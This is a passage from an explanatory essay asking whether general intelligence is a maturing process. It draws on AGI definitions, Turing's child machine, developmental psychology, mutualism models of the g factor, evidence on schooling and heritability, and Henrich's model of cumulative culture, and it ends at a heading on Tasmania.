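# Is general intelligence a process that matures? The argument from human cultural development

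## What does it mean to say that general intelligence is a process?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and to solve problems across many kinds of task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with that ability at or above the human level, though definitions differ. Many definitions take the finished-product view, in which general intelligence is a set of abilities that a system has or lacks at a given moment. Some researchers and philosophers hold the developmental view, that general intelligence is a process of growth with no final state. It builds up as a learner interacts with its surroundings and inherits knowledge from its culture. Supporters of this view argue from the way children develop and from the growth of human knowledge over generations.

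Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a version of the developmental view in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He starts with the history of the term "AGI". Chess programs could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else, so people called them narrow AI. Sutskever says "AGI" caught on as a reaction to that complaint, because people wanted a system that could do everything, more than from any careful idea of an end state of intelligence. A second term, "pre-training", then made the idea look achievable.

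An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts the text that should follow. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers inside the model, typically billions of them. Training sets these weights. A computer gives the model an example, measures how far off the prediction was, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The first and broadest round of training, called pre-training, uses a huge body of human writing. In a later round, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and its solutions are scored. Training then makes the steps that led to high-scoring solutions more likely and the steps that led to low-scoring ones less likely.

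After training, a model's weights usually stay fixed. If a user gives the model a new document, the model holds it in a temporary window of text that disappears when the conversation ends, as Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) explains. The model can still use the text in that window to improve its answers, for instance by picking up a company's house style from three sample letters. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the weights. In continual learning, a system keeps learning throughout its working life and retains what it learned before.

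More pre-training made models better at almost everything at once, so it looked like a way to reach AGI. Sutskever thinks the terms "AGI" and "pre-training" together overshot the target. By the standard they suggest, he told Patel, "a human being is not an AGI", because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning to make up the difference. He therefore imagines a successful superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) as an extraordinarily able 15-year-old, eager and rather ignorant, who goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error on the job.

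This picture depends on the premise that people learn far better than models do. Sutskever's example is a teenager who can drive after ten hours of practice, with nobody scoring each turn of the wheel. He grants that evolution may explain much of this, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for a very long time. He finds mathematics and programming better evidence, because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them and people still learn them reliably. This suggests to him that people have some general principle of learning that machines lack. The inference is reasonable but loose. A student who meets algebra at thirteen already has a language, years of counting and a school system, and Sutskever offers no way to separate what these contribute from what her brain does unaided.

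### The finished-product view

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, restated the mission in *Our principles* (2026) and kept the term AGI without defining it. The charter's definition compares a system's work with human work. It doesn't cover how the system acquired its abilities or whether it continues to acquire new ones.

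Patel suggested to Sutskever that OpenAI's charter describes a mind that can do every job, while Sutskever describes one that can learn to do every job, and Sutskever agreed. Patel's paraphrase makes the charter stricter than it is, since OpenAI wrote "most" work, not all of it. Part of the disagreement also depends on when one assesses the mind. The eager 15-year-old would fail OpenAI's definition on its first day in a hospital but might well meet it after five years there.

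The finished-product view can include learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists learning among the abilities an AGI should have and divides it into types, such as forming concepts, associating events that occur together, learning from reward and punishment, and learning by watching others. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports, treats intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a learner gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. A system can still have this efficiency at a given moment, even when it isn't learning anything.

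Talk of a "path" to AGI also differs from the developmental view. *Pathways to AGI* notes that Microsoft treats AGI as a point on a longer journey, and that a 2023 proposal for "levels of AGI" replaces the single threshold with a path. On these paths, the technology advances from one product to the next, and each product could still be complete when it leaves the laboratory.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, come closer to Sutskever. They want to replace AGI with an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and they too doubt that people are general. Sutskever doubts it because people lack knowledge, which they can gain by studying, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues doubt it because the human brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems even under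 ideal conditions, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. No amount of study would change that limit.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already answered a similar argument from Yann LeCun, one of the paper's four authors. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis wrote that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that brains are general because a system of that kind could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis also bases human generality, then, on what a brain could learn. He and Sutskever seem to differ mainly over whether "general" describes that potential or what a person can already do.

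### Origin, nature and location

"Intelligence is a process" can mean at least three things. It can be a claim about origin, that intelligence has to grow and nobody can make it ready-made. It can be a claim about nature, that intelligence is the continuing learning itself, so a system that stopped learning would no longer be intelligent, however much it could still do. Or it can be a claim about location, that much of what passes for a person's intelligence is in a culture's books, instruments and institutions rather than in the person's head. People who accept one of these claims often assume they have accepted all three, but the example of a newly qualified doctor shows why they should not.

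Consider a doctor on her first day of work, after a childhood, schooling and years of medical training. If no shortcut could have replaced these, the claim about origin is true of her. Now suppose that an injury that morning leaves everything she knows intact but stops her from forming new lasting memories. That afternoon she can still take a patient's history, reason about the symptoms and reach a diagnosis. Anyone who holds the claim about nature has to say that her general intelligence ended with the injury and that she is now using only what it produced. Someone who holds only the claim about origin can say that she is as intelligent as she was before the injury, though her knowledge will slowly go out of date.

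The injured doctor would even pass a test that LeCun favours. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he cites a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". She can work out a case unlike any she has seen, but she will have forgotten it by the next day. Intelligence is a continuing process only if it includes learning from new problems as well as solving them.

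The claim about nature can also hold where the claim about origin fails. If a machine assembled an exact copy of the uninjured doctor overnight, memories included, the copy would never have grown up. Its intelligence might still consist in the way it revises its judgement after every patient, and it would go on doing so on an island with no library and no colleagues. One could fairly object that the growing took place in the original. But if growth in the original is enough, the claim about origin may imply little about how most machines must be made. Software is easy to copy, so even if one system has to mature, its thousandth copy does not.

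As for location, the doctor prescribes based on trials she did not run and diagnoses with categories that other people worked out. She would help far fewer patients without the laboratory, the guidelines and the consultant. This would be true even if she never learned anything else, and it is equally true of the copy. The culture's store of knowledge has grown over generations, which researchers call cumulative culture, but a person can consult that store for forty years without changing much.

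The claims have different implications for an AI model with fixed weights. The model acquired its abilities through training, which fits the claim about origin, and largely from human writing, which fits the claim about location. But on a strict reading of the claim about nature, its general intelligence ended when training did, except for whatever in-context learning adds.

It is harder to say which claim Sutskever makes. A 15-year-old who must spend time on the wards before practising medicine illustrates the claim about origin, applied to medical skill. "A mind that can learn every job" sounds like the claim about nature but is weaker, because a system could be fully able to learn on the day of its release and still have to develop its medical skill.

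His forecast to Patel about what such learners would do fits this reading. He expects them to specialise. If one company spends heavily to make its AI superb at litigation, a rival whose AI is good at another trade will see no point in repeating the work. Patel objected that a single company could put copies of one learner into every job and then merge what they learned, which people cannot do. Sutskever called the argument valid but kept his intuition that the learners would specialise. If Patel is right, one model could end up with much of the knowledge that is now spread across a culture.

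The claim about nature needs a reason why learning should never end. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed offer one in their "big world hypothesis". Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises the hypothesis as saying that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, so an agent's picture of the world is always an approximation and needs constant updating. This is a good argument that a fixed system will become outdated, but neither it nor the example of the injured doctor yet shows that such a system lacks intelligence.

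### From Turing's child machine to open-ended intelligence

The idea of raising a machine is as old as the modern debate about machine intelligence. Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could play the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He guessed that this would take about a billion binary digits of storage. At his rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, the programming would take about sixty people fifty years of steady work, so he wanted a quicker method. He observed that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He therefore suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that the child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets.

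Turing expected the first child machines to fail, and compared the search for a good one to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. The search should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. He also argued that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments it gets, so the teacher needs a language as well. He warned that the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil.

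This is a modest form of the claim about origin. Turing recommended a childhood because it saved labour, and nothing in his argument rules out having the sixty programmers write the adult mind directly. The education he proposes also has an end, at which "one would obtain the adult brain", so one can accept his whole proposal and still hold the finished-product view.

Turing also came close to the claim about location. In a remark collected in Quotewise's *Alan Turing*, he says, "The isolated man does not develop any intellectual power". He thought that a person needs to spend about twenty years among others, absorbing their techniques, and may then add a few discoveries. He concluded that the search for new techniques belongs to the human community as a whole.

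The strongest form of the claim about nature comes from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (2014) argues that intelligent agents "do not appear ready made" and that human competence comes out of a long development, and concludes that this development is the core of general intelligence. The conclusion does not follow, because something that takes a long time to develop can still be distinct from its development, as a cathedral is distinct from the work of building it.

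Weinbaum and Veitas made a better argument a year later. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) criticizes a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition presupposes an agent, an environment, a boundary between them and a goal, and leaves out the process that produced them. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that it would be absurd to try to make the definition fully general by giving the agent a universal goal that covers all others, since whatever the agent does for some of the goals will work against others. Having a goal already means having a partial point of view, and acquiring one takes a kind of intelligence that the definition misses. On their account, general intelligence begins before problem solving, when the problems themselves are formed.

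Weinbaum and Veitas call this process open-ended intelligence. They describe it using the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's idea of individuation, the process by which a distinct thing forms, which Simondon thought was never quite finished. Their example is two people arguing. Either may change her mind, or the argument may get worse, and each partial agreement gives the pair a structure they did not have before. Weinbaum and Veitas find the same pattern in brains, markets and societies, and above all in natural evolution, which they think deserves to be called general intelligence more than anything else does.

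They even sketch a measure, for a population P of interacting parts at time t:

Int_t(P) = F(I_t(P), OC_t(P))

Here I stands for how strongly the states of the parts have become correlated with one another, compared with their surroundings, and OC, or operational complexity, for how many distinct behaviours the whole can show. Intelligence needs a balance of the two, because independent parts have a high OC but don't form a system, and parts in perfect lockstep have a high I but do nothing interesting. The formula's value changes as the system develops. Weinbaum and Veitas call the formula conceptual and acknowledge that it can miss the two-way exchange of information on which coordination depends.

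Their position is more compatible with the finished-product view than it sounds, because they present open-ended intelligence as a complement to the ordinary notion, not a replacement. They also admit that the concept "can never be spoken of clearly". This supports critics who find the developmental view too vague to test, but only against an extreme form of the claim about the nature of intelligence. An examiner could still test Turing's child machine at the end of its schooling exactly as he would test any other machine.

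## How does intelligence grow within one human life?

Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, which a teacher could fill. Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky, two psychologists who helped shape the modern study of childhood, both thought that children play a much more active part in their own learning. Piaget argued that children build their understanding by acting on the world. Vygotsky argued that they first do with other people what they later do alone.

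### Piaget and Vygotsky

In Piaget's account, a child approaches the world with schemes, which are organised ways of acting, such as grasping or, later, counting. She applies them to whatever she meets, so a baby who can grasp a rattle will grasp a spoon in the same way. When a scheme fails, she changes it, as when a baby who can't hold a large ball in one hand learns to use both. Enough such failures lead her to reorganise her schemes into a new structure, which lets her think about things that made no sense to her before.

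In Piaget's best-known demonstration, an adult pours water from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one while a child watches. Most four-year-olds say that the tall glass has more water. By about seven or eight, most children say that the amount is the same, and many explain that you could pour it back. Piaget thought that a child could not learn this just by being told. She has to work out for herself how height trades off against width, and until she does, she can only repeat the right answer without understanding it.

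Vygotsky wrote that "every function in the child's cultural development appears twice", first between people and then inside the child. In one of his examples, a baby reaches for something too far away, and his mother sees this and fetches it. Because she responds, the baby begins to direct the movement at her instead of the object, and the failed grasp becomes pointing. Vygotsky thought that deliberate memory, attention and reasoning develop in the same way, so he distrusted tests that a child takes alone. He imagined two ten-year-olds who both perform like eight-year-olds on their own. With a few leading questions, one solves problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other gets no further than problems for nine-year-olds. He called the gap between what a child can do alone and with help the zone of proximal development.

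Piaget and Vygotsky disagreed about why small children talk to themselves. Piaget thought they did it because they couldn't yet see things from a listener's position, and he expected the talk to fade as they became more sociable. Vygotsky thought it was conversation turning into thought. When he made a task harder, for instance by leaving out a pencil that the child needed, the talk nearly doubled. When he put children among others who were deaf or spoke a foreign language, it dropped, which would be surprising if the talk was never meant for anyone. Vygotsky's explanation seems to be the better one.

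They also disagreed about teaching. Piaget thought instruction has to wait until a child's mental structures are ready for it, while Vygotsky thought good instruction goes beyond what she can already do and helps her develop. Both accepted that intelligence has to grow, but Piaget's stages end in adolescence, with the ability to reason about hypotheses. In his theory, intelligence is nearly finished at that point, because adults keep learning but don't acquire a new kind of structure.

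### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Piaget and Vygotsky watched children work on particular tasks. Psychologists in another tradition give many people many different tests and compare the scores. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a pattern called the positive manifold. Haworth, Wright and colleagues (2010), in *The heritability of general cognitive ability increases linearly*, put the average correlation between diverse abilities at about 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Factor analysis, a statistical method for summarising correlations, can extract a single general factor, called g, that accounts for about 40% of the differences in scores.

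In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence in two. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems, such as finding the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Crystallised intelligence is the skill and knowledge a person has built up, such as vocabulary. According to his investment theory, people build crystallised intelligence by using their fluid intelligence to learn what their culture offers. Two people with equal fluid intelligence can therefore end up with very different knowledge if only one of them went to school.

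Fluid scores peak in early adulthood, whereas crystallised scores tend to keep improving. Whether a person's intelligence is still growing at fifty therefore depends on which kind is meant. The claim that intelligence never stops maturing is well supported for crystallised intelligence, but critics of the developmental view would call much of it knowledge rather than intelligence.

### A general factor with no single cause

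In Cattell's theory, influence runs one way, from fluid ability to knowledge. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* that it runs in every direction. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and those strategies help her use her memory more effectively. The model's mathematics comes from ecology. Suppose that lakes with clearer water also have more kinds of fish and healthier plants. A statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality from these measurements, but the factor need not correspond to any single thing in the lakes. The measurements can rise and fall together just because the water, fish and plants affect one another.

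In their mutualism model, each ability i has a level x_i that changes over time:

dx_i/dt = a_i·x_i·(1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i·Σ M_ij·x_j·x_i/K_i

Here K_i is the level ability i would reach without help, which depends on limits such as the speed and size of the brain systems behind it. The growth rate a_i sets how quickly it gets there, and M_ij is how much ability j helps it. The first part of the equation describes growth that is slow at first, speeds up and then levels off at K_i. The second part sums the help from all the other abilities, which lets ability i rise above K_i.

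Growth stops when dx_i/dt is zero. For two abilities that help each other equally, one can divide by a_i·x_i, multiply by K_i and rearrange, which leaves:

x1 = K1 + M·x2
x2 = K2 + M·x1

If both limits are 100 and M is 0.2, both abilities settle at 125, because 125 = 100 + 0.2 × 125. Suppose K1 alone were 120, as if the child had been born with a better memory. Substituting one equation into the other gives x1 = (K1 + M·K2)/(1 − M²), so her memory settles at about 146. Her other ability settles at about 129, though its own limit is still 100.

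This spillover is enough to produce a positive manifold. If K1 and K2 vary independently and by equal amounts from person to person, the finished abilities still correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), or about 0.38 when M is 0.2. But M must be below 1, because otherwise each ability keeps raising the other and neither settles.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When the abilities did not help each other and their limits were unrelated, the scores did not correlate. When the limits were correlated, as they would be if one underlying quantity affected all of them, the scores correlated at about 0.5. When the limits were unrelated but each ability helped the others slightly (every M_ij set to 0.05), the correlations were again near 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the scores well. Factor analysis can therefore give two simulated people a high g even though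 one might do well because of a good memory and the other because of a gift for language.

The model also explains why babies' test scores predict so little. A classic 1949 study found essentially no correlation between scores in the first three years of life and scores at eighteen. In the model, early scores depend mostly on starting values and growth rates. These drop out of the equations for the settled levels, so adult scores depend on the limits and the mutual help.

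The model supports the claim about origin very well, since general intelligence in it does not exist until the abilities have grown together. But the abilities stop growing once they reach their settled levels, which makes it hard to use the model to show that intelligence is never finished. A person who has reached 125 on both abilities stays there, and her general intelligence is then a state, as the finished-product view holds.

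### Was the general factor there from the start?

The rival view is that g is a real quantity that each person has from the beginning and that causes their test scores. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*, describe it as a stable trait that nobody can observe directly. Charles Spearman, who reported the positive manifold in 1904, thought of it as mental energy. Later candidates include the speed of nerve signals, brain size and working memory. All of these correlate with test scores, but none is widely accepted as the single cause.

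Scores from a single day of testing often cannot distinguish the two readings. Van der Maas and colleagues show that in some cases, including the simulation where every ability helps every other equally, their model and a one-factor model predict exactly the same correlations. They name findings that would count against mutualism, such as a measurement that correlates perfectly with g, or a strong general factor in infancy. A 2005 study of babies aged 7 and 12 months found that test scores correlated much more weakly than they do in older children. That favours mutualism a little, but tests for babies are hard to design, and a poor test also produces weak correlations.

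Following people over time works better, because the theories differ about how change happens. If a single factor drives all abilities, a large vocabulary should not by itself bring faster gains in reasoning. In investment theory, reasoning helps vocabulary grow but not the reverse, while in mutualism each helps the other grow. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* compares all three theories in 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary, and the mutualism model fitted the data best.

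Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight, tested in three rounds. When they simulated data sets of similar size in which a rival theory was true, their method correctly identified the rival almost every time, so it is unlikely that the method favours mutualism. But the study was observational, so a good school or a talkative family could have improved both vocabulary and reasoning. Because the youngest children were already six, the study also can't rule out a common cause at birth that mutual help later strengthens. Van der Maas and colleagues themselves expect a full explanation to combine several mechanisms.

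### What happens when experience changes

If intelligence grows through experience, changing a child's experience should change her intelligence. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project tested this with a randomized experiment, which researchers can very rarely run with children. Unlike stories of feral children, the experiment had a control group. In 2001 the project's researchers began recruiting 136 children, on average 22 months old, from six institutions in Bucharest. They drew names from a hat to decide which children would move to foster families that the project had found and trained, as *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes. They also followed 72 children of the same age who had always lived with their own families.

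The children in foster care improved, but *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* notes that they stayed well below children who had never lived in an institution. Charles Nelson and the other leaders of the trial reported in 2007 that the average IQ at age four and a half was about 73 in the group assigned to stay in institutions, 81 in the foster-care group and 109 among children raised at home. Because the trial assigned children to foster care at random, the gap of about eight points between the first two groups is good evidence that surroundings affect measured intelligence. *Early stress exposure* mentions a suggestion that leaving early was especially important, but the evidence for this is weaker because the age at which children left was not randomly assigned.

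The trial compared extreme neglect with ordinary family life. Someone who thinks intelligence is mostly innate can accept the result and argue that any normal home gives a child's abilities what they need, so more stimulation adds little. Research on schooling is more relevant to that argument because it concerns differences within the normal range.

Children who stay longer at school have higher IQs, but brighter children also tend to stay longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) therefore combined only studies with some way of separating these two effects, using 42 data sets covering 615,812 people. Some of these studies used changes in the law. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and different areas made the change at different times between 1955 and 1972. Researchers could therefore compare young men who had to stay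 on with others who could leave, using tests they all took for military service at about nineteen. According to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, each extra year of school added about 3.7 IQ points. Other studies compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a school year apart. In the remaining studies, researchers had people's test scores from before their schooling diverged, and checked whether those who then studied longer had gained more by a later test.

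| How the studies isolated schooling | Average gain per extra year (IQ points) |
|---|---|
| Earlier test score held constant | 1.2 |
| Change in compulsory schooling | 2.1 |
| Cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 |

The 5.2-point estimate needs some caution. The children took their tests at about ten, while still at school, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that had followed such children into adulthood. The children also gained more on tests of school subjects (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8). The 1.2-point estimate may be too high because a first test never measures ability perfectly, so some of the apparent gain from studying may be ability that the test missed. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* makes this criticism of research on higher education, where the effect shrinks once the analysis allows for such errors. The estimate based on changes in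 the law avoids both problems, and the effect showed no sign of fading in people tested as late as seventy-one. About two points a year is probably the safest figure, though nobody has shown that the gain keeps adding up year after year.

The changes in the law also raised scores on fluid tests, by about 2.3 points a year. This is surprising if fluid intelligence helps people gain knowledge but does not grow from it, and less surprising if abilities improve one another. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* also offers a more modest explanation, that school may teach strategies and test-taking skills that help with fluid tests.

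Average IQ scores have also changed across whole populations. They rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, which psychologists call the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found more recent declines in seven European countries.

Some researchers suspected a genetic cause for the decline, such as less able parents having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested this with the scores of Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. Full brothers share both parents, so a change in which families have the most children can't make younger brothers score differently from older ones. Yet the rise showed up between brothers, and so did the decline, which *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019) dates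 to men born after 1975. Bratsberg and Rogeberg conclude that any genetic effect was negligible, but they don't know what the environmental causes were.

### Why does heritability rise with age?

The most serious objection to this comes from hereditarians, who hold that differences in intelligence are mostly genetic. Heritability is how much of the variation in a trait within a population is due to genetic differences. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers can therefore get a rough estimate by measuring how closely test scores correlate within each type of twin pair and doubling the difference between the two correlations.

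Haworth and colleagues pooled six studies from four countries, with 11,000 pairs of twins. At an average age of nine, identical twins' scores correlated at 0.74 and fraternal twins' at 0.53, which puts heritability at about 42%. At seventeen the correlations were 0.82 and 0.48, which puts heritability at 68%. In a more careful analysis, heritability was 41% at nine, 55% at twelve and 66% at seventeen. Over the same years, the share of variation in scores due to growing up in the same home fell from 33% to 16%.

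If experience builds intelligence, one would instead expect differences in experience to explain more and more of the differences in ability as children grow and their experiences accumulate. A hereditarian can say that home and school merely supply the conditions in which a largely inherited ability develops. Tucker-Drob and Briley (2014) strengthen this case by finding that children's scores become more stable as they grow up, and that genetic factors account for almost all of this increase in stability.

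Haworth and colleagues prefer another explanation, that children choose more of their own experience as they get older, and choose partly according to their genes. A girl who finds reading slightly easier than her brother will read more, make friends who read and perhaps get harder books from her teacher. By seventeen, a small genetic difference has become a large difference in ability. In a twin study, all of that difference counts as genetic, although years of reading produced most of it.

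Briley and Tucker-Drob (2013), in *Explaining the Increasing Heritability of Cognitive Ability Across Development*, looked for signs of this in studies that had tested the same children repeatedly, with 11,500 pairs of twins and siblings in all. In early childhood, heritability rose because some genes began to affect scores for the first time. From about the age of eight, it rose because the effects of the same genes grew larger. This would be expected if children magnify small differences by choosing their surroundings, but also if the same genes have more effect as the brain matures. Neither analysis measured what the children chose to do, and the estimate of how fast the effects grew was imprecise.

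*Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* estimates heritability from the DNA of 6,495 unrelated British children. The estimate rose from 46% at age four to 56% at sixteen, but the rise was small enough that it could be due to chance. *The genetics of specific cognitive abilities* describes the puzzle that heritability rises with age for g but not, on average, for the separate abilities from which g comes. Van der Maas and colleagues explain the rise by assuming that genes act mainly on the limits, the K values, which dominate scores only later in childhood. But that should also raise the heritability of each separate ability, so the puzzle is a problem for their explanation too.

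Even if heritability were 66%, experience could still matter a great deal to how able a child becomes, because heritability concerns only the differences between people. Nearly all the twins in these studies went to school. If school raised every child's reasoning by the same amount, it would add nothing to those differences, and a twin study could not detect it. Similarly, in the Norwegian study of brothers, average scores rose and fell in a population where the differences between people were probably highly heritable throughout. The hereditarian evidence is much stronger against another idea that supporters of the developmental view might want to hold, that children with the same opportunities would end up equally intelligent. They would not, and the explanation from chosen experience is consistent with this, because it holds that genes strongly influence which experiences people choose.

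### What a gain in IQ measures

An IQ score measures how well someone does on a test relative to other people, on a scale where the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Someone whose score rises by two points answered more questions correctly, but she may have become better at thinking in general or only at some of the tasks in the test.

*Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* compared the test scores of 1,091 Scottish people at age eleven with their results on ten different tests at seventy. Those with more education did better at seventy than their childhood scores predicted, but the advantage was in particular skills, and a rise in g did not explain it. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob had a much larger collection of studies but could not determine whether education raised g or particular skills, because almost all of the studies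 reported separate tests.

The Flynn effect is uneven in the same way. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* lists gains in abstract reasoning alongside losses in rote calculation, and cautions that higher scores do not make younger generations smarter in practice. The recent declines in scores don't necessarily mean lower intelligence either. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that Norwegian conscripts have become worse at arithmetic and vocabulary, and cites researchers who point to calculators and outdated word lists as explanations.

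The theories also disagree about what counts as a general gain. If g is a single underlying quantity, a gain is general only when that quantity rises, and better scores on a few tests are a side effect of practice. Kovacs and Conway (2019) reject the single quantity and treat IQ as an index of many specific abilities, much as a share index summarises many companies. In the mutualism model, a gain can be partly general. When K1 rose from 100 to 120 in the example above, the average of the two abilities rose by 12.5 points, but the ability whose limit had not changed gained only about 4. A test that mostly measured the other ability would greatly overstate how much the rest of the mind had improved.

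## How does a culture come to know more than any of its members?

A year at school can raise a pupil's IQ only because earlier people worked out what to teach her. Written numbers, algebra and the germ theory of disease took many people many generations to develop, and a clever child alone on an island would come up with none of them. Supporters of the developmental view see this cumulative culture as a second case of intelligence growing, on a larger scale than in any childhood.

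### The ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this growth to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forwards but can't slip back. Suppose a village fishes with nets. A girl learns to tie the knots by watching her aunt. Years later she ties a double knot, perhaps by accident, and her nets stop tearing. Her neighbours see how many fish she brings home and copy her net rather than anyone else's. Their children learn the double knot as the normal way to make a net, so the next improvement builds on it.

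If children copied loosely, the double knot would be lost when its inventor died. If nobody departed from tradition, nets would never change, and if people chose at random which neighbours to copy, good changes would spread no faster than bad ones.

Other animals have traditions too, as *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* notes, and some invent things. Chimpanzees bite the ends of branches into crude spears for hunting bushbabies. Tomasello argues that ape inventions don't build up because apes copy one another too loosely to preserve an invention until the next one comes along.

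In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a tool, the children and the chimpanzees succeeded about 68% of the time. On social tasks, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes about a third of the time. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that small children are specially equipped to learn from other people, rather than cleverer than apes in general. But the experimenters were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage, and the children had already spent two years among people. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gap was there at birth.

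### Manioc and the collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* that human ability rests on a "collective brain", a network of people who learn from one another across a society and over generations. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a starchy root that feeds much of the Amazon but releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the rest for two days before baking it.

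Boiling manioc removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a cook who stopped there would notice nothing wrong, because the cyanide poisoning builds up over years. A sensible cook who judged each step by its visible results would drop the ones that protect her family. When the Portuguese took manioc to Africa, they didn't take the processing procedure with it, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent.

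On Henrich's account, nobody needed to understand cyanide for the procedure to develop. Families that happened to process their roots more thoroughly stayed healthier, and others copied them. This is plausible, but nobody recorded how it happened, and because the poisoning is slow, it would have been hard to tell which families to copy.

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that copying without understanding works only while conditions stay the same. A cook who moves somewhere with little water has to change the procedure, and if she doesn't know what the washing is for, she can't tell which changes are safe.

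### How many learners does a skill need?

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) had already worked out what this kind of copying implies for groups of different sizes. Suppose N people vary in their skill at making nets, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Most fall short. Henrich describes their results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its peak is a distance α below the expert's skill, so α measures the typical copying loss, while β measures the spread of the results. A few copiers in the upper tail surpass the expert, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment.

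Henrich starts from the Price equation, a general formula for how an average changes under selection, but a shorter route gives the same result. The average of a Gumbel distribution is 0.577β above its peak. The chance that one person's skill falls below a level x is exp(−e^(−(x − a)/β)), where a is the peak. The chance that all N people fall below x is that number to the power N, which is the same formula with the peak moved up by β ln N (ln is the natural logarithm). The best of N people is therefore, on average, β ln N above the group's mean:

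best = mean + β ln N

The next generation's mean is α below this, plus 0.577β:

new mean = mean + β ln N − α + 0.577β

Subtracting the old mean leaves the change in average skill per generation:

change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Copying loss lowers skill, and the chance to learn from the best of a large group raises it. A larger β helps because when everyone makes the same mistake, the next generation has nothing better to copy. Skill holds steady when the number of learners, N, equals e^(α/β − 0.577). With fewer learners, skill declines, even if everyone is as able and as keen to learn as before.

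| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed to avoid loss | Change with 800 learners | Change with 4,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +0.26β | +1.87β |
| 8 | 1,674 | −0.74β | +0.87β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −1.74β | −0.13β |

Each extra point of difficulty multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. A shrinking group can therefore lose its hardest skills while still improving its easier ones.

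### Tasmania

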